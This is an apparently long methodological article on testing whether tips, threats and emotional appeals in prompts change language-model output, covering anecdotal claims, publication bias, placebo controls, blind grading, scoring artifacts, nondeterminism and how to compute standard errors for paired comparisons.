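The outcome was the mean squared error, the average squared difference between a story's length and 200 characters. A story of 250 characters adds 2,500 to the total and one of 300 adds 10,000, so the result is very sensitive to a few stories that are far too long. A single story of 700 characters adds as much error as a hundred stories of 250.

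The results were erratic. Tips of $500 and $100,000 reduced the error, but with a $1,000 tip the average story was much too long. World peace was the best reward, and the threat of death worked better in capital letters. For most incentives, the lengths were not statistically distinguishable from those under the plain prompt. A few p-values were below 0.05, but Woolf did not rely on them, writing that picking them out of so many comparisons would be p-hacking.

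He then tried the rewards and penalties together, which gave 100 combinations (including no incentive), with 30 stories for each. He reran the six best with 200 stories each, which was sensible because the best of 100 combinations usually leads partly because of luck. The winning combination was a promise of true love for success and a threat of losing all friends for failure.

Woolf's second experiment measured article quality. GPT-4 wrote one news article for each of the 100 combinations and also judged the articles. The score was the probability it gave to answering "Yes" when asked whether the writing needed no edits. The scores followed no pattern. The best article came from a prompt that promised to make the model's mother proud and threatened it with losing its job, both of which had done badly in the first experiment. One of the top articles came from the prompt with no incentive.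 But with one article per combination, the experiment could have detected only a very large effect.

Woolf's verdict was "inconclusive", although he still thought tipping had some effect. At the start of the post, he had written that he had a "strong hunch" that tipping works. The programmer Simon Willison linked to the post on his blog and quoted the hunch but not the verdict (Willison, 2024).

Woolf changed the model, the task and the outcome, so his results can't confirm or refute Vogel's. Priming researchers would call his test a conceptual replication rather than a close one.

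### Why the claims spread

Chance alone can lead many people to report sincerely that a useless prompt trick works. Suppose 1,000 people each compare one answer produced with the trick to one produced without it. If there are no ties, about 500 of them will see an improvement. If everyone repeats the comparison, about 250 will have seen the trick work twice. After five comparisons each, about 30 will have seen it work every time, and they will be very hard to persuade that it does nothing.

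People who see an improvement are also more likely to tell others. Suppose one in five of the 500 posts about it, and one in fifty of the other 500 does. Readers will see 100 posts in favor and 10 against. If the trick did help and won 60 percent of the time, they would see 120 posts in favor and 8 against, which looks about the same. Readers can learn almost nothing from the number of testimonials unless they know how many people tried the trick.

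Comparing five answers with five is only slightly better. Suppose the lengths of answers to the same prompt have a standard deviation of 20 percent of the average. Then about 190 of 1,000 people who repeated Vogel's comparison with a useless sentence would get answers at least 11 percent longer with it. In Vogel's favor, the four conditions came out in the order anyone would predict, from the refused tip to the $200 offer, and chance would produce that order only one time in 24. But many people were trying tricks on ChatGPT that month and only striking results get attention, so the order is weaker evidence of a real effect on length than the mild evidence it would be if Vogel had been the only one.

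A number makes a result easier to share. "Eleven percent longer for $200" is a measurement that fits in a headline, but the number of runs and the outcome measured are harder to fit.

A claim can rest entirely on the speaker's authority rather than on a measurement. At a live recording of the *All-In* podcast on May 20, 2025, one of the hosts mentioned getting "sassy" with Gemini. Google's co-founder Sergey Brin replied that "all models tend to do better if you threaten them", for example with physical violence, according to the transcript in The Singju Post. He added that people feel weird about this and so don't talk about it much. He didn't mention a test, a task or a figure before the conversation moved on.

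Brin may well know of experiments inside Google, but his remark doesn't describe one that a tester could repeat. News sites reported the remark anyway, including Windows Central in *I'm going to kidnap you*. The website Passionate Geekz quoted a version that had passed through a Chinese news site and included the words "based on our tests". Those words are not in the transcript, so the round trip through translation added a claim of evidence that Brin did not make.

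Brin was not the first to make the claim either. Woolf recalls that in March 2023 he added "or you will DIE" to a chatbot's instructions, and it then followed a long list of rules it had been breaking. He found the trick by accident and does not report how often the chatbot followed the rules with and without the threat.

Negative results spread much less widely. Aider's negative finding about emotional appeals is one bullet point in a long post about file formats. Most people who try a prompting tip and see no effect won't write about it, so prompting advice has the same publication bias as priming research.

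Model updates make the original claim hard to check. *Sam Altman says ChatGPT should be 'much less lazy now'* reports that by early 2024 the head of OpenAI was telling users that the laziness problem had improved. If a tip had helped by counteracting laziness, it might have stopped helping then. Someone who tried it later and saw no effect could not tell whether Vogel had been wrong or the model had changed.

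This also gives believers an excuse for any failure. In *LLM prompt superstitions* (2025), ava describes hearing from a colleague that "Take a deep breath" makes a model more thorough, and compares such tips to schoolyard rumors about secret button sequences in video games. When a tip fails, the reason could be bad luck or a hidden moderator, such as a new model version or a trick that was meant for Gemini and not ChatGPT.

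There is little research on how prompting advice spreads. *Wordflow* (2024) lists online communities where people exchange prompts and tips, and marketplaces where they buy and sell them. *Who Controls the Conversation?* (2026) summarizes earlier studies that treat prompting as a social practice involving creativity and collaboration. Neither paper measures how far a piece of advice spreads or whether popular advice is good.

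The best figures come from *Divination by Prompt* (2026), a study of people who use language models for fortune-telling and discuss it on Xiaohongshu, a Chinese social media platform. In most topic categories, between 10 and 25 percent of comments asked for a prompt or offered one. The exception was advertising by human fortune-tellers, who had a commercial reason not to share their methods. In discussions of lottery predictions, users worked together at length on how to phrase the request.

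No prompt can predict a fair lottery draw, so the wording can't matter here, yet people still worked together to refine it. This is only one unusual use on one platform, but it shows that people actively sharing a prompt isn't evidence that the prompt works.

### When corrections are distorted too

In 2025, Meincke and colleagues tested tips and threats and found little effect on average. News coverage also changed this result as it spread. Ukrainian News reported in *ChatGPT is no longer afraid of your threats* that most modern chatbots "no longer respond" to threats and promises of rewards.

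The headline's "no longer" implies that models used to respond to threats, a claim the test did not support. To show such a change, researchers would have to find an effect in older models and then fail to find it in newer ones on the same questions. The evidence on older models is mixed, since the tip that Salinas and Morstatter tested helped one Llama 2 model and hurt another.

Ethan Mollick, one of the researchers, also used the phrase, telling the Knowledge at Wharton podcast that offering a bribe "no longer" really makes a difference. He may have had another of his studies in mind, in which persuasion techniques such as flattery and appeals to authority made a model more likely to comply with requests it would normally refuse, like calling the user a jerk. He said that larger and newer models were harder to persuade. But that study measured compliance, so it does not show that tips ever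 made answers more accurate.

Search Engine Journal's *Researchers Test If Sergey Brin's Threat Prompts Improve AI Accuracy* distorts the results in a different way. The line under the headline states that threatening a model "sometimes works", because scores on some questions rose by up to 36 points. Scores on other questions fell by almost as much, and some of the changes in both directions were due to chance. The article later reports the researchers' conclusion that the strategy is ineffective, but many people read only the first lines.

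### A form for restating a claim

Once the record is complete, a tester can rewrite the claim as one sentence that a test could disprove. Vogel's claim becomes "When GPT-4 Turbo answers a request for the code for a simple convnet, adding 'I'm going to tip $200 for a perfect solution!' will raise the average length of the answer by about 11 percent, compared with the same request alone."

Most people who repeat the advice want a different effect, which has to be stated as a separate claim. An example is "Adding the same offer to 200 coding tasks that a current model sometimes fails will raise the share of programs that pass their tests by at least 3 percentage points, compared with the same tasks without the offer." Evidence for the first claim doesn't support this one. Brin's remark specifies only a threat, the direction of its effect and "all models", so anyone testing it has to choose everything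 else, and a negative result will count only against the version they chose.

The form is below. If the original source doesn't give the information for a blank, the tester should fill it in and mark the entry as their own choice.

> When ________ (model and exact version) attempts ________ (task and number of questions), adding ________ (exact text and its place in the prompt) will ________ (raise or lower) ________ (outcome and method of scoring) by ________ (amount), compared with ________ (the other prompt).
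>
> Earliest source and date: ________
>
> Runs per condition in that source: ________
>
> Blanks filled in by the tester: ________

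## Designing a fair comparison

The tester now has to turn the claim on the completed form into a set of prompts. The comparison is fair if the tip is the only difference between the prompts that could affect the answer. This is hard to achieve because a sentence about a tip also makes the prompt longer and usually asks for good work. *From Prompts to Constructs* (Lin, 2027), a review of psychological research on language models, describes a cultural study that prompted a model in Chinese when it played Chinese people and in English when it played Americans. Any difference in the answers could have come from the language or the culture, and more runs would not have shown which. The researchers also needed to have the model play Chinese people in English and Americans in Chinese.

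### Several wordings of the offer

"I'm going to tip $200 for a perfect solution!" is one of hundreds of ways to offer a tip. If a tester uses only this wording and finds an effect, they can't tell whether it came from the offer of money, the amount, the exclamation mark or the word "perfect".

Salinas and Morstatter tried offering tips of four sizes "for a perfect response!" and adding the sentence "I won't tip by the way." The table gives the percentage of correct answers across their 11 tasks. The last row is for a prompt that doesn't mention tipping, in which they rewrote the question as a command.

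| Change to the prompt | Llama 2, smallest | Llama 2, largest | ChatGPT |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 41.8 | 65.0 | 78.6 |
| Refuses to tip | 35.3 | 63.1 | 78.0 |
| Offers $1 | 52.0 | 62.1 | 78.2 |
| Offers $10 | 52.6 | 61.0 | 78.3 |
| Offers $100 | 50.6 | 59.0 | 78.2 |
| Offers $1,000 | 47.8 | 56.9 | 78.1 |
| Command instead of question | 49.4 | 64.3 | 78.3 |

For the smallest model, the gain from a tip ranged from 6 to 11 points depending on the amount, and the command alone added almost 8. For the largest model, accuracy fell as the offer grew, and refusing to tip did less harm than any offer. Salinas and Morstatter also compared individual answers and found that ChatGPT answered similarly whether the prompt offered or refused a tip. ChatGPT may have been sensitive to any sentence about tipping, regardless of what it promised.

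The four tip offers differ only in the amount. A better set would also vary the grammar, the tone and the condition for payment. If tips had no effect and each wording had its own control, all four wordings would beat their controls by chance about one time in 16. With six wordings, this would happen about one time in 64. The tester should publish the result for every wording, because an average gain of 2 points can come from four gains of 2 or from one gain of 14 and three losses of 2.

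A model can write the wordings to be tested. Zhao and colleagues compared emotional sentences written by people with ones written by a model on a set of medical questions, and neither source had a systematic advantage. Fixing the wordings before seeing any results matters more. In *Position Matters More Than Channel*, a study of how false advice in a prompt misleads a model, Ni (2026) repeated the main experiment with an independently written prompt. Ni fixed the new prompt before running it and found the same pattern.

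### Placebo text

Drug trials use a placebo because patients can improve just from taking a pill. Prompt tests need a similar control because extra words can change accuracy whatever they mean. *The Illusion of Robustness* (Zhang, Koyejo and Yang, 2026) tested this by putting about 10,000 tokens of made-up words before benchmark questions. Average accuracy usually changed little, but Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite's score on GPQA Diamond rose by 8.5 points. If the added text had been a long emotional story, a tester who compared the result only with the bare question could have attributed the gain to the story's emotional content.

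Short additions can also change performance. In *Meaningless Tokens, Meaningful Gains* (2025), inserting strings of slashes into math problems raised one small model's accuracy from 63.6 to 66.8 percent, while inserting question marks lowered it to 58.2 percent. The researchers picked the best-performing length for each symbol, so the reported gain is probably too large and the reported loss too small.

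A placebo text is neutral added text of the same length and position as the feature. The effect of the feature is then the difference in performance between prompts with the feature and prompts with the placebo. In *Right Tool, Right Job* (2026), adding French–English vocabulary to the prompts of a small model trained only on French seemed to raise its scores on English tests by 5 to 9 points. When the researchers also tested unrelated entries of the same kind, the real vocabulary raised accuracy by 2.33 points and the unrelated entries by 2.60, so the content of the vocabulary had contributed nothing. The rest of the original gain came from mistakenly using an English answer template for the plain prompts and a French one for the prompts with added vocabulary.

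A bad placebo can mislead as much as no placebo. If it damages the task, the tip will look good by comparison. *Form, Not Content?* (2026), a preregistered study of code repair, reports that the pilot version of its placebo destroyed the task, which the researchers corrected in a registered amendment. If the placebo helps with the task, it can hide a real effect. The control text in *Illusory Pattern Perception Drives Spurious Inference in Large Language Models* (2026) was an instruction to give a clear, properly formatted choice with a brief explanation. That suited a study designed to rule out the effect of any generic instruction, but it is not neutral.

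Vogel's sentence needs a second kind of control because it asks for "a perfect solution", and asking for perfection might help even without a tip. *HEART* (2025) compares emotional prompts that tell a model to revise its answer with neutral versions that keep the instruction but drop the emotion, such as "Could you please take another look?" Similarly, the control for Vogel's sentence should ask for a perfect solution without offering a tip.

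### Position in the prompt

The offer of a tip can go in the system prompt or in the user's message, and within the message it can come before or after the question. Many tests change the location and the order at once, because a system prompt always comes before the question and people tend to put a tip in the user's message after the question.

Ni separated the two by putting the same paragraph in three places: at the end of the system prompt, at the start of the user's message, and after the answer options. The test used one open model, Qwen3.5-27B, and multiple-choice questions that it otherwise almost always answered correctly. With a bare note naming a wrong answer, the model's error rate was 10.9 percent when the note was in the system prompt and 21.7 percent when it came after the options. Adding a persuasive false argument to the note reversed the pattern, with an error rate of 67.2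 percent when the paragraph came just before the question and 40.4 percent when it came after the options. Moving the paragraph from the end of the system prompt to the start of the user's message, which hardly changes its position in the text, changed the error rate by only a few percentage points.

False advice is a much stronger influence than a tip, so these error rates don't show how much tipping affects performance. The finding about system prompts may not hold for other models. *Prompt Design at Scale* (2026) compared placing the same block of rules in the system prompt and in the user's message, ahead of the task in both cases. Moving the rules to the user's message changed how well models followed them, from a gain of 6.6 points for Claude Haiku to a loss of 8.7 points for Gemini Flash, with no clear difference for Claude Sonnet 5.

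A tester who can try only one position should use the end of the user's message, where most people put a tip, and limit the conclusion to that position. If the test puts the tip in the system prompt, every condition needs a system prompt, even if it is a single bland sentence. Otherwise only the tip condition has one, and the comparison mixes the effect of the tip with the effect of having a system prompt.

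### Several tasks and several models

The Llama 2 results above show why a comparison needs more than one model, and newer models differ too. Zhang and colleagues measured how much the made-up words changed each model's success on each question. The changes in one model were uncorrelated with those in another, with an average correlation of 0.00 on MMLU-Pro, a broad multiple-choice benchmark.

The tasks must leave room for the model's score to rise or fall. GPT-4.1 appeared very stable on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of extremely hard questions, but it got only 3.8 percent right without the added words, so its score could not fall much. A model that already gets 99 percent right can barely improve.

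A tester looking for questions of middling difficulty can make a useless tip look effective by choosing questions the model failed once. Suppose a model solves a certain kind of coding task half the time. If the tester keeps only the tasks the model failed on a first attempt and retries them with a tip, the model will solve about half of them even if the tip does nothing. The tester has to rerun the plain prompt on the chosen tasks and compare the tip with those new runs. Results that skip this step are easy to recognize, because the plain prompt scores at or near zero on tasks that are not especially hard.

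### Correctness, length, format and refusal

Offering a tip could change an answer's correctness, length, or format, or lead the model to refuse the task, so a tester should score each of these separately. The tester can check correctness by, for example, running a program's tests, measure length in words or tokens, and check whether the answer has the format the prompt asked for. The tester should also count answers that do something else, such as replying to a threatening email instead of answering the question.

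The way a tester handles refusals can reverse a result. Suppose a model attempts all 200 tasks with the plain prompt and gets 120 right, or 60 percent. When the prompt offers a tip, the model refuses 20 tasks, perhaps saying it can't accept money, and gets 114 of the other 180 right. If the tester drops the refusals, the tip appears to raise accuracy to 63.3 percent, but accuracy across all 200 tasks fell to 57 percent. The main analysis should count all the tasks, because a user who receives a refusal doesn't have a working program.

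In Ni's tests, the model left answers unfinished most often under the strongest advice, so leaving those answers out would have biased the comparison. Ni recalculated each difference twice, first counting every unfinished answer against the difference and then counting every one in its favor. Where the two calculations disagreed on the direction of an effect, Ni made no claim about it.

Testers should not use length as a measure of quality, because a model can make an answer longer by repeating itself. A longer answer also has more room for whatever they are counting. *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?* (2026) deals with this by including a prompt that asks for an answer of similar length but doesn't mention sources. Without it, the researchers could not tell whether models invent citations because the user asked for them or because a long answer has more places to put them. A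 claim that offering a tip produces more examples, detail or caveats needs the same control. Length can still be worth reporting separately, since some people want longer answers and others pay by the token.

### Blind scoring

When a person or a model judges style, helpfulness or clarity, the grading has to be blind, or the grader's expectations can affect the scores, as they did with the stopwatches in Brussels. The tester gives each answer a random code, keeps the list of codes and conditions in a separate file, and shuffles the answers. The grader sees only the question and the answer, not the full prompt. Before grading, the tester runs a program over all the answers, including those from the plain prompt, to delete sentences that mention tips or money. After grading, the tester can check the blinding by asking the grader to guess which answers followed an offer of a tip. With 200 answers,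 half from each condition, a grader who can't tell the conditions apart will usually guess between 86 and 114 correctly. A score of 150 means that something in the answers reveals the condition.

Researchers can also keep graders unaware of the question under study. In *Flaw or Artifact?*, Hua, Tang and colleagues (2025) asked three students to mark answers as right or wrong and told them that the work was for a research paper, but not what the paper was about.

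Model graders, often called judges, are cheap and can be blinded in the same way, but they make their own mistakes. *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) describes a test with 1,000 medical conversations in which researchers kept each answer the same and reversed the grading criterion, so that a good judge would always reverse its verdict. Two open models, Gemma and Llama, reversed theirs in only 17 and 32 percent of the pairs, respectively, which suggests that the criterion had little effect on their verdicts. The wording of the grading instructions can also change the verdict. *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026) compared two equivalent instructions on ten questions, with 20 trials each, and the majority verdict changed on several questions.

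If a judge scores long answers higher and the tip makes answers longer, the tip will appear to raise quality even when the grading is blind. A tester can look for this bias before the experiment by giving the judge pairs of answers with the same content and different lengths. *Judge Reliability Harness* (2026) includes such a check. It also tests whether the judge gives the same score to answers that differ only in layout or phrasing, and whether the verdict changes when an answer is altered so that it should. *JudgeSense* (2026) cautions that a judge sometimes gives different verdicts under identical instructions, so the tester has to measure that variation and subtract it before attributing differences to the wording.

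### Is prompt sensitivity real or a scoring artifact?

The best-known evidence that small changes in a prompt matter comes from 2023 models. *Quantifying Language Models' Sensitivity to Spurious Features in Prompt Design* (Sclar, Choi and colleagues, 2023) changed only the layout of prompts, such as the capital letters in a label or the symbol between a label and its text. It sampled ten layouts for each of 53 tasks. The median gap between the best and worst layout was 7.5 points, and the largest was 76 points, for the middle-sized Llama 2 model. Layout could also reverse a comparison between models. When one of the two larger Llama 2 models led the other by at least 2 points under one layout, it had a 14 percent chance of trailing by at least 2 points under another.

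Salinas and Morstatter found something similar when they changed the output format. The largest Llama 2 model got 68.8 percent right when asked for answers in JSON, a common data format, and 56.2 percent when asked for XML, another format. ChatGPT's accuracy varied less, staying at or above 78.0 percent when they added a greeting, thanks or extra space.

More recent work finds that sensitivity to prompt changes depends on the kind of question. In *Prompt Robustness Is Task-Dependent*, Kamal, Patwary and colleagues (2026) gave models from four families factual questions and questions about opinions or values, and varied the prompts in seven ways. They measured the share of prompt versions that produced a model's most common answer, which averaged 0.849 for factual questions and 0.787 for opinion questions. The gap was larger for layout changes (0.873 versus 0.743) and almost zero when words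 were replaced with synonyms.

Changing the order of the answer options had by far the largest effect, with a score of 0.485 even for factual questions. This score is hard to believe, because models from these families usually get well over half of such questions right, and a model that picks the correct option in most orders agrees with itself in most orders. The scoring may have compared the letters instead of the options they labeled. A model that always chose the right answer would then look inconsistent, because the letter for that answer changes with the order.

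Hua and colleagues argue that much of the sensitivity in the literature is an error of this general type. The usual program for scoring multiple-choice questions ignores what the model writes and picks the option label with the highest next-token probability. But one of the prompts Hua and colleagues tested asks for an answer in the form "I have chosen option [choice]". The likely next token is then "I", and the ranking of the few unlikely labels doesn't reliably show which option the model would go on to name. Open questions have a similar problem, because a program that counts matching words gives "Fifty years" only half credit when the answer key has "50 years".

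To measure the problem, they ran seven models on six benchmarks with 12 prompt templates for each. They scored the answers with the usual automatic rules where these existed, and again with a model judge, Gemini 2.0 Flash, which saw the question, the correct answer and the model's response. The open model Gemma 2 scored anywhere from 25 to 90 percent on ARC-Challenge, a set of school science questions, under the automatic rules. The standard deviation across templates was 28 points. With the judge it was 0.5 points. (They also give a range of 17 points for the judged scores, but 12 scores with that range would have a standard deviation of at least 3.5 points, so the range was probably 1.7.)

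They also checked whether the templates ranked the models in the same order. A correlation of 1 would mean that every template gave the same ranking. Separately, students marked one model's answers to 50 questions from each benchmark under all 12 templates.

| Benchmark | Ranking correlation, automatic rules | Ranking correlation, model judge | Questions with the same result under all 12 templates |
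|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-Challenge | 0.30 | 0.92 | 86% |
| OpenbookQA (elementary science) | 0.42 | 0.74 | 80% |
| GPQA Diamond | 0.15 | 0.50 | 52% |
| MATH (competition problems) | 0.96 | 0.96 | 68% |

The correlations cover seven models for MATH and four open models for the other benchmarks. On MATH, the automatic rules did as well as the judge because the program could recognize equivalent expressions. Accurate scoring is therefore the remedy, and it doesn't always require a model judge. Older models showed the same pattern. For a chat version of the smallest Llama 2 model, switching to the judge cut the standard deviation from 14.1 to 1.8 points and raised average accuracy from 37 to 56 percent, because the automatic rules had marked many correct answers wrong.

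This is strong evidence that the early figures were inflated. Sclar and colleagues scored most of their results by ranking the probabilities of the possible answers, the method Hua and colleagues criticize. But the new experiments did not repeat the old ones, so nobody knows how much of the 76-point gap would remain with better scoring.

The argument applies only to average accuracy, and individual answers can still be sensitive to the prompt. On GPQA Diamond, the students found that 24 of the 50 questions were right under some templates and wrong under others. Zhang and colleagues also used a model to grade answers, and they subtracted the differences that random sampling alone would produce. GPT-5.5's average accuracy changed by no more than 0.9 points on any benchmark, but its success rate on individual GPQA Diamond questions rose or fell by 4.9 points on average. *FormInv* (2026) reworded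 mathematical theorems and sampled each answer eight times to separate reliable changes from random ones. DeepSeek V3 reliably failed on 4 percent of the reworded theorems and Claude Haiku on 35 percent, although the second figure could be anywhere from 23 to 50 percent.

Better scoring also can't settle questions that have no correct answer. In *The Unsampled Truth*, Schwager, Hau and colleagues (2026) had 13 small open models fill in personality questionnaires as five different characters. They crossed the characters with five equivalent versions of each of four prompt parts. For many questionnaire items, the wording and the answer symbols accounted for more of the variation than the character. They read the answers from token probabilities, so some of this effect may also come from the scoring method.

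Even the judged scores vary enough to matter for a test of tipping. On ARC-Challenge, most models' accuracy had a standard deviation between 0.5 and 1 point across templates. The difference between two templates varies about 1.4 times as much, so two reasonable ways of asking the same question can easily differ by a point. A 1-point gain from a tip, measured with only one wording, is therefore not unusual. A 30-point gain would be a reason to check the scoring program first.

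### A complete set of conditions for testing a tip

The earlier claim about coding was that offering a tip raises the share of working programs on 200 tasks by at least 3 percentage points. To test this, the tester uses the same system prompt every time, "You are a programming assistant." The user's message contains the task and the line "Put the finished program in one code block." The tester then adds one sentence from this table.

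| Tip | Same request, no money | Placebo |
|---|---|---|
| I'm going to tip $200 for a perfect solution! | I'm going to need a perfect solution for this! | I'm going to walk 200 meters to the station! |
| There is a $50 tip for you if every test passes. | What I need from you here is that every test passes. | There is a 50-seat bus for visitors if the garage closes. |
| I tip people well when their work is correct, and that includes you. | I expect people to do work that is correct, and that includes you. | My neighbors water plants when their garden is dry, and that includes Sundays. |
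| A correct program earns you a bonus of 100 dollars. | A correct program is the one thing I need today. | A local train takes you a distance of 100 miles. |

The three sentences in each row have the same number of words and the same final punctuation. The second row shows why the middle column is necessary. The phrase "if every test passes" reveals that there will be tests, which might lead a model to write more careful code.

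Each sentence is tested separately in three places: the end of the system prompt, the start of the user's message and the end of that message. That makes 36 prompts per task. Three more prompts have no added sentence. One is the plain prompt, and another is an identical copy of it, which shows how much results differ when the prompt hasn't changed. The third is a positive control, which adds an example input and its correct output. Running all 39 prompts once on 200 tasks gives 7,800 answers per model, or 23,400 for three models.

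| Outcome | How to score it |
|---|---|
| Correctness | The program passes all its tests. Refusals and missing programs count as failures. |
| Length | Number of tokens in the whole answer, and separately in the code. |
| Format | The answer has exactly one code block. If it has none, the scoring program searches the rest of the answer for code and records that it had to. |
| Refusal | The answer contains no attempt at the task. A blinded grader checks these. |

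Suppose that, averaged over wordings and positions, programs pass 60 percent of the time with the plain prompt, 61.5 percent with the placebos, 64 percent with the requests and 64.5 percent with the tips. A tester who compared only tips with the plain prompt would report a gain of 4.5 points and consider the claim confirmed. The other conditions show that 1.5 points of that gain come from adding any sentence, 2.5 from asking for correct work and 0.5 from offering money. Someone who only wants better programs could get 4 of those 4.5 points by asking for correct work.

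The effect may also differ between wordings. If the four tips differ from their matching requests by +5, +1, −1 and −3 points, the average is still 0.5. A tester who tried only one wording would have recommended tipping if it was the $200 sentence and warned against it if it was the $100 bonus.

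## Measuring run-to-run variation and choosing the number of runs

In the invented results above, the pass rate was half a percentage point higher with the tips than with the matching requests, a difference of one program in 200 tasks. Rerunning identical prompts could easily change the score by more than that. A tester therefore has to measure how much results vary when the prompt stays the same, then collect enough answers to detect a useful effect despite that variation.

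### Why identical prompts give different results

Random sampling is the most familiar cause of run-to-run variation. Fixing the seed makes the draws repeatable for one prompt, but chance can still affect a comparison between two prompts. Adding a sentence to a prompt changes the probabilities of the later tokens, so the same random numbers can lead to different words.

Identical prompts can get different answers even at temperature 0. *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (Thinking Machines Lab, September 2025) traces this mainly to changes in batch size, the number of requests a server processes together. Computers round after each addition, so adding the same numbers in a different order can give a slightly different total. Batch size affects the order of the additions and varies with the number of users, so the scores of the candidate tokens also vary slightly. This usually makes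 no difference, but it can change which token the model picks when two are nearly tied.

The company gave an open model, Qwen3-235B, the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at temperature 0 and got 80 different answers. The answers were identical for the first 102 tokens, after which 992 gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and 8 as "New York City". After the engineers rewrote the server's arithmetic so that batch size no longer mattered, all 1,000 answers were identical. In a test with a smaller model, the change increased the time for 1,000 requests from 26 seconds to 42. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) describes a similar mode for an open-source server program, but users of commercial APIs usually can't choose how the provider runs the model.

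For short answers, the variation at temperature 0 is small. Chen, Qian and colleagues (2026), in *Noise Floor Audit for Agent Benchmarks*, ran three models ten times each on 150 tasks that required the model to call software functions. Depending on the model, one to four tasks changed between pass and fail across the ten runs. The difference between two runs' scores had a standard deviation of 0.3 to 1.1 points. Faghih, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Revealing what benchmark scores hide*, found that rerunning a question at temperature 0 changed whether the answer was correct in 0.2 to 4.9 percent of cases. *MemCode* (2026), which tests a memory system for AI agents, reports six runs on 1,540 questions at temperature 0. The best run answered 13 more questions correctly than the worst, a difference of 0.84 points.

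Results vary more from run to run when the model works through more steps. *ReasonBENCH* (Potatmitis, Ramani and colleagues, 2025) tested ten reasoning strategies, many of them multi-step, and ran each one 30 times. The spread between runs was about as wide at temperature 0 as at 0.7, and sometimes wider. The best strategy beat its nearest competitor in only 77 percent of head-to-head runs, so someone who ran each once would have had almost a one in four chance of not seeing it win. *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* gives a likely explanation. Reasoning models write out long working before they answer, and a tiny rounding difference in an early token can lead to a completely different line of reasoning.

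Miller (2024) warns in *Adding Error Bars to Evals* that lowering the temperature to get steadier results can also distort a test. Suppose a tip raises a model's chance of answering a true-or-false question correctly from 49 to 51 percent. At temperature 0, the model goes from always wrong to always right. If the tip instead raises the chance from 60 to 90 percent, the model is right with or without the tip, so the test shows no effect. Testers should use the temperature that people use in practice.

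Providers can also change a model without changing its name. Chen and colleagues recorded the model identity that the provider returned with each answer, and set their program to stop if it changed. This precaution works only if the provider reports the change. A tester should send the requests for all conditions in shuffled order. If every plain prompt runs on Monday and every prompt with a tip runs on Tuesday, any change in performance from an update on Monday night will look like an effect of the tip.

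Rerunning the same questions doesn't measure the variation that comes from the choice of questions. A tip might help with sorting tasks and hurt with date calculations, so a different set of 200 tasks could give a different average effect even if the tester knew the success rate on every task exactly. Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, calls this data noise, and calls the variation between answers to the same question prediction noise.

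### Measuring the noise floor

The noise floor is the difference a tester measures between a prompt and an identical copy of itself. *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026) compares this to measuring the same object twice to learn how precise a ruler is. The researchers were comparing ways of training a model, and when they repeated the same training with only the random seed changed, they realized they had been reporting differences smaller than their method could measure.

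The tester gives the identical copy of the plain prompt the same number of runs, shuffling and scoring as every other condition. Suppose the plain prompt and its copy each run once on 200 tasks, and 48 tasks pass with one and fail with the other. If the model solves a task with probability p, two runs will disagree on it with probability 2p(1 − p). The formulas below use v, the average of p(1 − p) over all tasks. It is therefore about half the share of tasks on which the two runs disagree. Here that share is 24 percent, so v is about 0.12.

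With this v, the difference between the scores of two identical prompts has a standard deviation of √(0.24/200), or about 3.5 points. The scores will differ by more than 3.5 points about a third of the time, and by more than 6.8 points about one time in 20. If a tip "adds 5 points" in one run of 200 tasks, the gain could be chance, because identical prompts differ by at least that much about one time in seven.

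The tester should calculate the noise floor from the results for individual questions, because the two copies can get the same overall score by chance. In Wang's simulation of five runs on 100 questions, noise estimates based on the five overall scores had about 500 times the variance of estimates based on the individual questions.

Comparing identical copies of a prompt also checks the experiment for errors. If the copies differ by 12 points on 200 tasks, the cause is probably a scoring bug or a difference in when they ran. If every repeated answer is identical at a temperature well above 0, the provider may be returning stored answers. On a fully deterministic server, identical copies score exactly the same, but a change in score after adding the tip may still not be an effect of the tip, because a placebo sentence can also change the result wherever two tokens are almost equally likely.

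### The standard error of a paired comparison

Benchmark reports often compare models or prompts without estimating chance variation. Miller gives an example with two fictional models. One wins on two of three benchmarks, by 2.7 and 3.1 points, and the other wins on the third by 2.5 points. Judging by the standard errors, only the 2.5-point win is distinguishable from chance, because that benchmark has 5,000 questions.

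The standard error is the standard deviation a measured effect would have if someone repeated the whole test many times with new questions and new runs. A 95 percent confidence interval extends about 1.96 standard errors on either side of the measured effect. Suppose we measure the effect of a tip by having the model answer each of Q questions R times with the tip and R times without it. We can then calculate the standard error in three steps.

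1. One answer scores 1 if it is correct and 0 if not. If the model is correct with probability p, this score has a variance of p(1 − p). The average of R answers has a variance of p(1 − p)/R.
2. The tester subtracts the average without the tip from the average with it. Subtracting two independent averages adds their variances, so the difference has a variance of about 2p(1 − p)/R, assuming the tip changes p only slightly. Over all questions, this averages 2v/R.
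3. The true effect of the tip also varies between questions. If s is the standard deviation of the true effects, the measured difference on a randomly chosen question has a variance of s² + 2v/R. Averaging over Q questions divides this by Q.

The result is

variance = (1/Q)[s² + 2v/R]

and the standard error is its square root. Miller gives a more general version for comparing two models.

This comparison is paired, so both conditions use the same questions. Pairing keeps differences in question difficulty, which are usually much larger than the effect of a tip, out of the comparison. Suppose v is 0.12, the model's overall accuracy is 60 percent, and each condition gets 25 runs on its own random set of 200 questions. The standard error of the difference would be about 3.5 points, because one set might be easier than the other. If both conditions use the same 200 questions and s is 5 points,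 the standard error is 0.8 points.

The table shows what happens with 200 questions, v = 0.12 and s = 0.05 as the number of runs increases.

| Runs per question and condition | Total answers | Standard error (points) | Effect detectable with 80% power (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 400 | 3.5 | 9.7 |
| 5 | 2,000 | 1.6 | 4.4 |
| 10 | 4,000 | 1.2 | 3.2 |
| 25 | 10,000 | 0.8 | 2.2 |
| 100 | 40,000 | 0.5 | 1.4 |
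| Unlimited | Unlimited | 0.35 | 1.0 |

The last column is 2.8 times the standard error. A result is significant at the usual 0.05 level if it is at least 1.96 standard errors from zero. For 80 percent of tests to pass that threshold, the true effect has to be another 0.84 standard errors beyond it, or 2.8 in total.

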